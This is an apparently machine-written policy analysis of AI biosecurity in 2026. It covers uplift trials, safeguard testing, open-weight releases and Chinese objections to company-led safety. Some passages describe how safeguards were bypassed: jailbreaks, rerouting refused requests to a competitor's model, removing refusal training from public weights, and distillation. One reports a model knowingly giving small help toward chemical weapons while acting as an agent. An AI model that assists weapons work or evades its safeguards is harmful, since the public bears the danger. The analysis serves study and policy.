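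None of these ratios measures how much more likely an attack has become. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a repeat of the Cambridge trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. This is an informed guess, but a reasonable one, because most people never try to cause an outbreak and those who do face obstacles that the trial left out.

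### Skilled users and newer models

Results for novices may reveal little about trained biologists, who may get more out of the same chatbot. Developers have become more worried about this group. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), the company's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous research, but it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

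The evidence for this concern is more limited than the evidence on novices. Companies have relied on expert reviewers and computer-based tasks. No developer has published a trial of trained biologists doing laboratory work with and without a 2026 model that is as large as the Cambridge trial. This gap matters because an expert needs less help than a novice to do serious damage.

AI agents could also give less skilled people some of an expert's abilities by running specialist software for them. In a RAND report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models. All seven could name a suitable biological tool for a given function, and many scored around 80%, but their scores fell when the question described a realistic project. The agents could operate the two tools in the study, but most could not do so consistently,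 often because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help, so even a knowledgeable user might struggle to get dependable results.

Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Claude Opus 5 scores higher on virology questions than o3, one of the models in the Cambridge trial, but novices using it may not do better in the laboratory. The Cambridge participants worked on separate tasks with supplies already in the building, so the trial did not test whether AI helps someone obtain materials, set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. None of the trials described here tested chemical weapons skills in a laboratory.

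Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small test from November 2026 in which the AI company asked 20 novices to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used its new Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model already available. Assessors looked for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. This suggests that releasing Beam would add little to what people can already get, but no group used the internet alone, so the test cannot show how much either model helps. Nobody did any laboratory work, and Reflection says the result is not statistically significant and its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

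### How well the safeguards hold

Published figures on the strength of safeguards come mostly from the companies themselves. In early 2025 Anthropic published a test of its classifiers against 10,000 software-generated hostile prompts. The model gave harmful answers to 86% of the prompts without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which would amount to 38,000 extra refusals in 10 million conversations.

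Testing a filter with software-generated prompts is a weak substitute for testing it against a determined person who learns from each failure. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of its filter that February, four of the 339 participants got through all eight stages. That is a good result if the filter only faces casual users, but a poor one if it has to stop the most persistent attacker.

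Government testers have had more success than the public did. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had examined, though the work had become harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Seven hours would not deter a state weapons programme, but it could put off an impulsive user, and it gives a company that monitors accounts far more suspicious activity to notice. Outside teams, among them Shanghai AI Laboratory in *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (July 2026), have continued to defeat safeguards on leading open and closed models.

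Even when no one tries to bypass them, safeguards let through a good deal of dual-use material, as Scale AI's chemistry test showed. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards. Leading closed models, however, often refused the RAND researchers' requests or had their answers blocked, especially when a task involved viral proteins, even though the tasks were simplified exercises.

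Differences in the models and tasks help explain why these results seem to conflict. The computer-based study used 2025 models, most of which had weaker filters than the strongest models have now, and the RAND tasks named dangerous viruses, the kind of signal filters are built to detect. Companies have built their strongest protections around recognisably dangerous subjects, so models are more likely to answer a request that avoids those subjects or has an obvious peaceful purpose.

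Safeguards can also weaken when a model operates a computer as an agent rather than answering in a chat. *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (Axios, February 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways" in certain settings where they operated a computer. The tests do not show that this help would have made a difference to anyone, but they do show that a model's refusals in chat are an unreliable guide to its behaviour as an agent.

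### What Anthropic saw on its own service

The September report provides evidence from real users. Anthropic describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. All were working scientists, and several had links to state institutions. They lived in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude and hid their locations to use it. The company banned their accounts.

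| Research | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| A grant application for work on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread better and evade immunity, at a military research institute | Blocked every exchange about the application |
| Planning and data analysis for research on how avian influenza adapts to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest |
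| A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity, at a state-associated laboratory | Let it through; Claude Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of venom toxins and a computer system for redesigning them, with painkillers among the stated aims, in a state-supported programme | Let most of it through |
| Computer redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | Let most of it through |

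Newspaper headlines about "blocked" weapons work fit only the chikungunya case well, and the block there did not last. The scientists used a platform that resold access to Claude, and its operator returned within days of the ban. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit its written results. In the influenza case, the safeguards limited the quality of the help. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models provided mainly clerical support, though the company is assessing its own work.

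In the two toxin cases, the classifier worked as Anthropic designed it to. The company built it to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, but these researchers were experts working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned both accounts for breaking its rules on location. If the same scientists had lived in a country that Anthropic serves, it would not have had that reason to ban them.

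The report is good evidence that scientists in state-linked programmes will go to some trouble to get American models. It also shows that a company can learn things that inspectors and intelligence agencies may not. For example, one of the toxin researchers wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague.

Anthropic's report does not show that anyone was making a weapon. "We do not assert that they intended harm," Anthropic writes of the scientists. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, goes further. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes him describing the cases as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Weber may be right, but the published details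 do not establish it.

Outsiders cannot check the details of Anthropic's report. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries and some of the agents and techniques, because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. That is a fair reason, but readers must then rely on one company's interpretation. The report's main recommendation is to offer advanced biological abilities only through programmes for vetted users. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this recommendation because it already sells access on those terms.

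The cases also cannot show how common such work is, because they are only the most notable examples that Anthropic found, and the report gives no estimate of what the company missed. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some had notable dual-use potential.

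### Why legitimate research looks the same

The orthopoxvirus application that Nathan Paxton cited as a case of attenuation shows why a filter struggles. The applicants wanted to learn which viral genes disable the body's defences. Their text would be much the same whether they meant to weaken a virus or strengthen one, because the difference lies in how someone later uses the result.

Asking scientists about their work might not reveal whether it serves a weapons programme. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that they were doing basic or defensive work. Some learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. A researcher in such a programme could describe their project to a chatbot honestly and still mislead it. Anthropic adds that users who openly state malicious intent are usually unsophisticated, so a filter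 that looks for declared intent will tend to catch the least capable people.

Contextual clues, such as a military employer, a false location or deliberately vague descriptions, can have innocent explanations. Armies study infectious diseases to protect their own soldiers, and researchers keep unpublished work confidential. Hiding one's location is especially weak evidence of a weapons purpose, because any scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve must do so to use Claude, even for research on crop yields. Several clues together are stronger evidence. The chikungunya case worried Anthropic because the research itself was troubling and a military institute was to carry it out under an application that presented it as civilian.

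Vetting users would not have easily resolved these cases, because some users were backed by credible institutions that were themselves part of the concern. To accept or reject these users, Anthropic would have had to judge whether a foreign government was running a weapons programme, and BWC members have no agreed way to determine that about one another.

Safeguards therefore do the most against novices interested in known weapons, whom the laboratory trial suggests AI has so far helped only modestly. They do much less against trained scientists working on something new, who may gain more from current models. The trial used 2025 models, so the classifiers may be protecting against a larger danger from novices than it measured. But a company that tightened its filters enough to stop the toxin researchers would also stop people developing painkillers.

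A refusal also protects less when another model will answer. When Claude would refuse a request, the chikungunya scientists' platform sent it to a competitor's model with looser safeguards, so Anthropic's block reduced the danger only to the extent that the other model was less useful. Anthropic reports a related problem with distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. It accuses several Chinese laboratories of doing this with Claude on a huge scale. In Anthropic's own experiments, distilled models gained dangerous abilities, including biological ones, even when the copied answers contained little biology, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over.

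## What happens once a model's weights are public?

If Claude refuses a request, the user can take it to a rival company's model, but that company can also refuse or close the account. Nobody has that power over a model whose weights are public, because anyone with a copy can run it on their own or rented computers, where the developer doesn't see the questions or the answers.

Trained refusals come with the weights, but further training can remove them, usually without removing what the model knows.

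| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | With public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Users can only look for prompts that get around it | Anyone with a copy can undo it |
| Classifiers | Check requests and answers | Run only if whoever hosts the model installs them |
| Account checks | The developer can limit or ban a user | The developer has no account to check |
| Repairs | The developer fixes a flaw for everyone at once | Old copies keep the flaw |
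| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Copies stay in circulation |

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That is nearly right for someone who runs their own copy, but few people can do so with the largest models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Most users must go through a hosting company, which can add its own filters. Anzen Research warns that some of the refusal figures in its audit of Kimi K3 reflect the hosting provider's behaviour as well as the model's. Hosts are therefore a second point of control, but a weak one, because users can change hosts or rent the machines directly. The protection from size is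 also temporary. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the leading systems within a year or less.

### How far behind are open models?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best systems. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, reports that the lag in cyber abilities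 was six to seven months in October.

Neither estimate is specific to biology, but Epoch's general index shows how far open models have come. Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released with its stricter weapons safeguards, scores 143.4. GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High in biology, scores 150.0. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published with open weights in April 2026, scores 151.6. The margins of error overlap, and general ability is not the same as skill in virology, but anyone can now download a model about as capable as the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI thought needed extra protection.

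Reflection, the American company that published the weights of its Beam model in November, compared 13 open models on biology. On a test of 107 questions about problems in virology laboratories, experts averaged 21.1%. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored highest at 56.4%, and Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied at 52%. Anthropic reported 59% for Claude Opus 5 on similar virology questions, although the two companies may have used different versions of the test. On another test, about work with dangerous human pathogens, every open model beat the expert benchmark of 31%, and Beam scored highest at 61%. Both tests were written, and novices in the Cambridge trial got much less help from chatbots than such scores would suggest.

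Chinese companies led in open-weight models in autumn 2026. GLM-5.3 ranked highest among them on Epoch's cyber index in October, and Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max took the first two places on both of Reflection's tests of broader biological knowledge.

Most biological AI tools were open long before chatbots of this quality were. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading tools, 82.5% of which had at least one open-source component. Of the tools the analysts classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The analysts found no correlation between a tool's openness and how much it could help with misuse, so developers do not seem to have held back the riskier ones.

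### What safety testers found

In September 2025 the American testing centre, then called CAISI, reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The requests were not specifically about weapons.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often, and in more detail, than American ones. Publicly known jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. It also tested the American models with their developers' classifiers switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only its training as a safeguard. The comparison fairly reflects what ordinary users encounter, but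 it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from refusal training. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it only tried prompts and did not modify the model.

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published their assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They examined only cyber abilities and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot then published the weights under its own licence, as TechInformed reports.

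In July, the security company Mindgard, whose researchers work from Lancaster University, found that it could get Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and a version of K3 to explain how to make biological weapons, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. Moonshot did not reject the findings but criticised Mindgard for making them public. The finding is better evidence about the models' safeguards than about the danger they pose, because a model that agrees to help may still give wrong instructions.

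Reflection's comparison is the widest. It gave 13 models 398 high-risk biology requests that a chatbot for the general public should refuse, and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk requests, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%. Those ten included all the Chinese models but also Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, so nationality doesn't fully explain the difference. Beam still answered 97.2% of the harmless requests, which suggests that an open developer can train a model to refuse far more without making it much less useful. However, Reflection was testing its own model, and it used three of the models in the comparison as judges.

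### Making a release safer

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that less of it can be extracted once someone removes the model's refusals. The makers of the DNA model Evo 2 excluded viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later trained it further on data from 110 such viruses, and the altered model gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering the training data is not enough on its own.

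The evidence for chatbots is somewhat more encouraging. In August 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, Britain's AI Security Institute and other organisations reported that they had trained small language models on text after filtering out material relevant to biological threats. The models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing material and did no worse on unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. They were also a small fraction of Beam's size, and a larger model may be able to work out more of what the filter removed. Filtering out such material is not yet routine. Reflection removed duplicate text, personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data, but leaves filters for particular harms to future models.

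Developers can also test for the worst case before they publish a model's weights. In 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b by acting as a well-resourced attacker might, training it to stop refusing and then to do as well as possible at biology and cyberattacks. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models, but OpenAI judged the difference too small to advance what was already available. OpenAI then published the weights. This is the right kind of test for a release because it measures what an attacker could end up with. But the result depends on how good the simulated attacker was, and better methods may appear after the weights are out.

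Other developers have also tested models before publishing their weights. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of a programming model under Meta's safety framework, whose thresholds cover helping low-skilled people with medium-impact weapons and skilled people with high-impact ones. The testers judged that an open release was unlikely to increase either risk.

Reflection used a "marginal risk" standard, meaning the danger a release adds beyond what people can already download. Part of its evidence was a small trial of novices, in which the group using Kimi K3 had a much higher average score than the group using Beam. But eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 and nine of the ten using Beam scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but the trial can't establish that.

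Because the standard has each developer compare its model with the best one already public, each can truthfully report that its model adds little risk. The tenth model released this way may be far more dangerous than the first, even though no single release made a material difference. A fixed capability threshold would catch this gradual increase, but a company that respects one has to hold back a model while its competitors publish theirs.

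Some developers release models in stages. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. Such a delay helps more against cyberattacks than against disease, because a company can repair software in days, while a new vaccine takes months at best. For biology, giving only vetted scientists the dangerous version makes more sense. The American company EvolutionaryScale took roughly this approach with its protein model ESM3 in 2024. It published the weights of a small version trained without data on viruses and listed toxins, and offered the larger versions through its own service.

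The last option is to keep the weights private. Alibaba withheld the weights of the newest edition of its flagship Qwen series, a change for a company whose models are among the most downloaded in the world. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models before release. In October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and the draft might also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. These decisions were about cyberattacks and strategic advantage, and the bans that Ding and Anderson describe do not extend to biology. But in November Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' biological abilities would "soon" reach a point where they could do harm. If Chinese developers come to share that view, they already have a precedent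 for withholding weights.

### The case for publishing

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign. The signatories accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that publication lets more people find and fix weaknesses, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They had an example from that summer. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its investigators' work as an attack and blocked it, so the investigators used open models instead. Biologists have the same problem when a classifier blocks their vaccine work.

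American officials also support open models for a strategic reason. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them partly so that American models would become standard around the world. China's own global action plan, published the same month, supported open-source cooperation and help for developing countries. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons, since open weights win them users who can't get American services or don't trust them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) attributes open releases to strategy as well as ideals, and questions whether Beijing would keep tolerating them. The draft export ban suggests that Beijing's tolerance has limits.

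Europeans tend to defend open models on grounds of independence. A hospital or ministry that runs an open model on its own computers keeps its data in-house and does not depend on a company in California or Beijing. The preamble to the EU AI Act credits open models with contributing to research and economic growth, and the French company Mistral has published the weights of many of its models.

Without open models, poorer countries may have no advanced model at all. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, linked "responsible openness" with fair access to computing power and data. An open model is cheaper, a local team can adapt it to its own language, and no foreign company can cut off access. Developing countries make the same complaint about unequal access under Article X of the BWC.

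These arguments are strong for open models in general but weaker for the narrow ability to work with dangerous pathogens, which few hospitals or ministries need from a chatbot. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether developers can remove that ability without harming the model's others, and filtering studies have so far only partly resolved this.

### What the law exempts

The EU AI Act excuses providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". A model trained with more than 10^25 operations must undergo the same testing for weapons risks whether its weights are open or closed. California's SB 53 treats publishing a model for others to use or modify as deploying it.

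In practice the compute thresholds matter more than the exemption. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, GLM-4.7 4.4 × 10^24 and DeepSeek-V3.2 4.2 × 10^24. All three fall below the European threshold and far below California's, so neither law would automatically require their developers to assess weapons risks. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk, and newer Chinese models may exceed the threshold anyway. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but this would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

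American export controls generally exempt published information. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule to control the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not open ones. Under that rule, a company could have needed a licence to sell a closed model abroad but not to publish the same model's weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. In China, a company needs no general approval to publish weights, though the draft export ban could change that for some models.

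### What is left for each route

Once a model's weights are public, its developer's safeguards are limited to decisions made before release about what to train on, how hard to test, and whether to publish at all. Public weights also limit how long the safeguards on closed models are useful. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a closed company's refusals delay anyone able to switch by roughly that long. Hall raises this difficulty in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, published shortly before Trump and Xi met in September. An opinion article in Just Security proposes American testing standards for open and closed models alike. The federal standards agency could write these standards but could not make them binding, and buyers who refused to use an untested model would not stop anyone else from downloading it.

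None of the existing treaties mentions AI, let alone model weights, and inspectors could not count copies of a file as they count drums of a chemical. Governments could still agree on what developers must test before publishing a model. This needs an international agreement because one country's restraint achieves little if companies in another publish an equivalent model a few months later. Some developing countries would probably object under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, and China would have to reconcile such a rule with its support for open technology.

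The bans on biological and chemical weapons still apply, whichever model someone used. As more capable weights become public, prevention depends more on the physical steps, such as buying equipment, growing an agent or ordering DNA. Sellers can check the orders for equipment and DNA.

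## What do Chinese critics object to in company-led safety, and are they right?

A company that keeps its model's weights private decides which requests the model refuses, who may open an account and when to change the rules. The companies with the best-known safeguards against weapons misuse are American, so people elsewhere are subject to rules they had no part in making. Chinese critics state some of their objections to this arrangement openly, while analysts infer others from principles that China applies to trade and arms control in general.

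### What the critics have said

Chinese officials seldom discuss company safeguards against weapons directly. In the 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office opposed "abusing the concept of national security and export control measures" and complained that a few countries restrict developing countries' peaceful use of science "in the name of nonproliferation". Both passages are about what governments do, but the complaints could also cover an American company that turned away a foreign virologist, and Chinese officials may well see it that way.

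China's premier, Li Qiang (not the military law scholar of the same name), came closer to the subject in July 2025. He told a Shanghai conference that AI risked becoming the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr. The obstacles he named were a shortage of AI chips and limits on exchanges of scientists, so he was mainly complaining about access.

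| Objection | What Chinese officials and commentators have said | Explicit or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms judge public dangers without a mandate | No single enterprise can solve AI's problems, and a few companies should not dominate the field | Explicit on AI in general, inferred for weapons safeguards |
| Companies can withdraw their promises | Biological weapons need binding law | Inferred |
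| Foreign users cannot inspect the safeguards or appeal | All countries should take part equally; Washington should not cut off foreign users | Explicit on lost access, inferred for inspection and appeal |
| Restrictions serve commercial or strategic advantage | Washington uses chip controls and sanctions to hold China back | Explicit, though mostly about governments |
| A state's own military use escapes | Unrestricted military use of AI is dangerous | Explicit on military use, inferred for company safeguards |
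| Talk of catastrophe justifies containing China | American warnings about AI are fearmongering | Explicit |

### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government cited national security in its letter but gave no details of the concern. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both versions for all customers and left its other models running.

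The Commerce Department had used a private letter to require Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national used either version, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. So legally this was a licence requirement, not a ban. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

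The dispute was about hacking, not biology, and accounts differ on who found the problem. Chow (2026), in the South China Morning Post report *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, wrote that officials had reportedly found ways past the safeguards. According to 鲍, in the mainland Chinese account *上线仅四日就遭下架，Fable 5和Mythos 5被美政府列出口管制，Anthropic服从但不认同*, an American official told Axios that another company claimed to have done so. 陳, in *Fable5被下架引發AI監管「武器化」猜測！OpenAI憂被牽連 矽谷擔憂打擊*, a Taiwanese summary of reporting by The Information, identified that company as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique it saw had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find.

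The department eased some of the limits on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and would work with the government on standards for future models. Fable 5 became available to the public again. Mythos 5 returned only for vetted American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), which cites a trade publication.

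### Who decides, and for how long

When a company sets a weapons threshold, it decides how much risk strangers should bear. If the threshold is too high and somebody starts an epidemic with the model's help, the victims will include people who have never used the model. Defenders of the companies can reply that a business needs no mandate to turn away a customer, and that nobody else knows the models as well. This is a good defence of refusals, because declining a question does little harm to other people. It is a weaker defence of releasing a model, which can expose people to a danger they were never asked to accept.

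Anthropic largely agrees with the critics on this point. In the June statement it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts", but objected that the order had come without one. According to 陳, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative American think tank, called the order a form of backdoor licensing that would be hard to reverse. David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, defended the government, saying it had acted reluctantly after Anthropic refused to cooperate.

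The episode complicates the Chinese objection to company-led safety, because a public authority overruled the company and Chinese commentators disliked that too. In a China Daily opinion article, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, Wang and Zhang (2026) called the attempt to restrict AI with export controls "naive and futile". They objected to one government deciding for everyone, which is closer to China's argument for the UN than to a general argument for putting governments rather than companies in charge.

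The objection about mandates applies at least as strongly to Chinese companies that publish model weights. Moonshot set its own date for releasing Kimi K3, and Chinese law did not clearly require it to test the model for weapons risks first. People outside China had no say in that decision either, and nobody can now reverse the release.

The evidence also supports the objection that companies can withdraw their promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the White House accord that six companies signed in September has no legal force. Some promises are now harder to abandon because the European Union and California have turned parts of them into law.

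Treaties aren't permanent either. Under Article XIII of the BWC, a member can withdraw on three months' notice if it tells the other members and the Security Council which extraordinary events have threatened its supreme interests. A company can change its safety policy overnight without outside approval, and at most has to publish its reasons under state law. A treaty therefore gives other countries a warning and an explanation, and makes withdrawal embarrassing, but it can't stop a country determined to leave.

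Chinese self-regulation has the same weakness. The commitments that 18 Chinese companies reported on in July 2025 are voluntary, and so is the Shanghai framework, which sets red and yellow lines. To be consistent, a Chinese critic who wants American safeguards to be binding would have to ask for the same in China.

### Users outside the United States

Foreign customers lost Fable 5 on a Friday evening without notice. A bank in Jakarta that had built the model into its software, for example, would have had no one to appeal to, and Anthropic could not have told it the government's reasons because the company had not received them in detail. American customers also lost access, but they could complain to their own representatives. Only Anthropic and the government were parties to the settlement that restored the service, and much of what the public knows about its terms comes from a letter that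 Bloomberg saw.

The June order took little from users in China, because Anthropic already refused to serve them. In September 2025 the company extended that ban to companies anywhere with majority owners based in China or other restricted regions, as Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee on its behalf. The June order therefore mainly affected users in countries that Anthropic was willing to serve, including American allies, and they lack recourse too.

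Wang and Zhang add that Anthropic shut the models down because it had no practical way to check users' nationality, identity and purposes. Anthropic said only that it had to do so to comply, but its September report on scientists who hid their locations supports their point that such checks are difficult. An appeals process would have the same problem, because a scientist contesting a refusal must first prove who they are and what the work is for, which may be no easier than passing the original check.

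Open weights answer part of this objection, because neither government can switch off a downloaded copy, and many people seem to value that. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September, according to *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026). They handled about two-thirds of the traffic from what OpenRouter calls the Global South. Price probably explains much of this growth.

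China's openness is not guaranteed either. The export ban that its Commerce Ministry drafted in October could restrict overseas use of leading Chinese models, leaving foreign users in roughly the position that Fable 5's customers were in. One earlier sign of the same thinking is a July Financial Times headline, included in a reading list in the Hoover Institution's *AI's Wider Availability Is Good for China* (2026), about Beijing consulting companies on how to stop the West acquiring advanced Chinese technology.

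### Safety or advantage?

Chinese officials are most direct when they accuse Washington of using security as a cover for competition. When American officials threatened to investigate Chinese AI companies over distillation, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of sanctioning Chinese firms on "various fabricated grounds". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September the ministry called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter, and accused Washington of seeking technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power. China Daily's August opinion article *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) described American controls on chips, chipmaking and cloud computing as a "three-pronged containment strategy".

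These statements are all about chips and distillation. Whether the charge also fits weapons safeguards depends on the safeguard. Refusals and classifiers apply to Americans as well as foreigners, and blocking an American student's question about a virus does nothing to contain China. They also have drawbacks for the company. Anthropic acknowledged that many Fable 5 users found its safeguards too broad, and that keeping customer data for 30 days to study jailbreaks carried "real costs" with customers.

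The critics are largely right about bans by region, though. Chhabra told the senators about Anthropic's ban in testimony that accused the Chinese Communist Party of seeking "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies, and Anthropic openly wants the United States to stay ahead. Safety and national rivalry also mix in practice, since Anthropic relied on its location rules to ban the scientists who were redesigning toxins. Anthropic could answer that such work is more worrying in a rival state's laboratories than elsewhere, but it withheld the countries' names, so nobody outside the company can judge how far rivalry affected its concern.

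The evidence from June is mixed. Restricting access by nationality is a poor defence against a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use one just as well. But export law applies to foreigners, so officials may have chosen nationality only because that was the legal power they had. They dropped the controls once Anthropic had satisfied them about its safeguards, as one would expect if security was their main concern. The return of Mythos 5 only to American organisations is better evidence that officials wanted an advantage, although Anthropic had limited that version to a few users from the start.

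Western writers make similar accusations. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China while some of them won large defence contracts. But companies don't always have a commercial interest in restrictions. Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, points out in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) that Nvidia wants to keep selling chips to China because it fears losing the market. She adds that American start-ups worry that only large companies could afford to comply with complicated safety evaluation and registration rules.

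Cai also thinks American pressure could backfire. If Washington tries to exclude Chinese models, she expects competition to shift from closed American models towards a worldwide open-source system. Chinese companies would first face higher costs, and any leap in their abilities would take a long time. Her argument is about markets, but it also matters for weapons safeguards, because excluded users would move to models that no company can monitor.

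Some Chinese scholars, too, see AI exports as a source of advantage. *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by Di Dongsheng, urges the use of state subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. The essay is not government policy, but open models can serve a state's interests, as restrictions can.

### When the military is the user

In early 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic because the company would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon cleared Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, for classified work. AFP's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026) reports that Chinese Defence Ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin warned in March that excessive military use of AI could lead to a world like the one in the *Terminator* films.

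Jiang was not talking about biological weapons, but applied to them, the objection is that a company's safeguards can do little to restrain the government that has power over the company. The Pentagon dispute partly supports this. Anthropic refused its own government, and when it went to court, a federal judge paused the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. But the refusal harmed the company, and the Pentagon could turn to another supplier.

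A military laboratory doing defensive research might also pass a company's vetting, since the BWC permits such research. The company would have no good way to show a foreign government that the work was defensive. This gap is China's best argument for verification in the debate over company safeguards, because treaty inspectors could at least question the laboratory.

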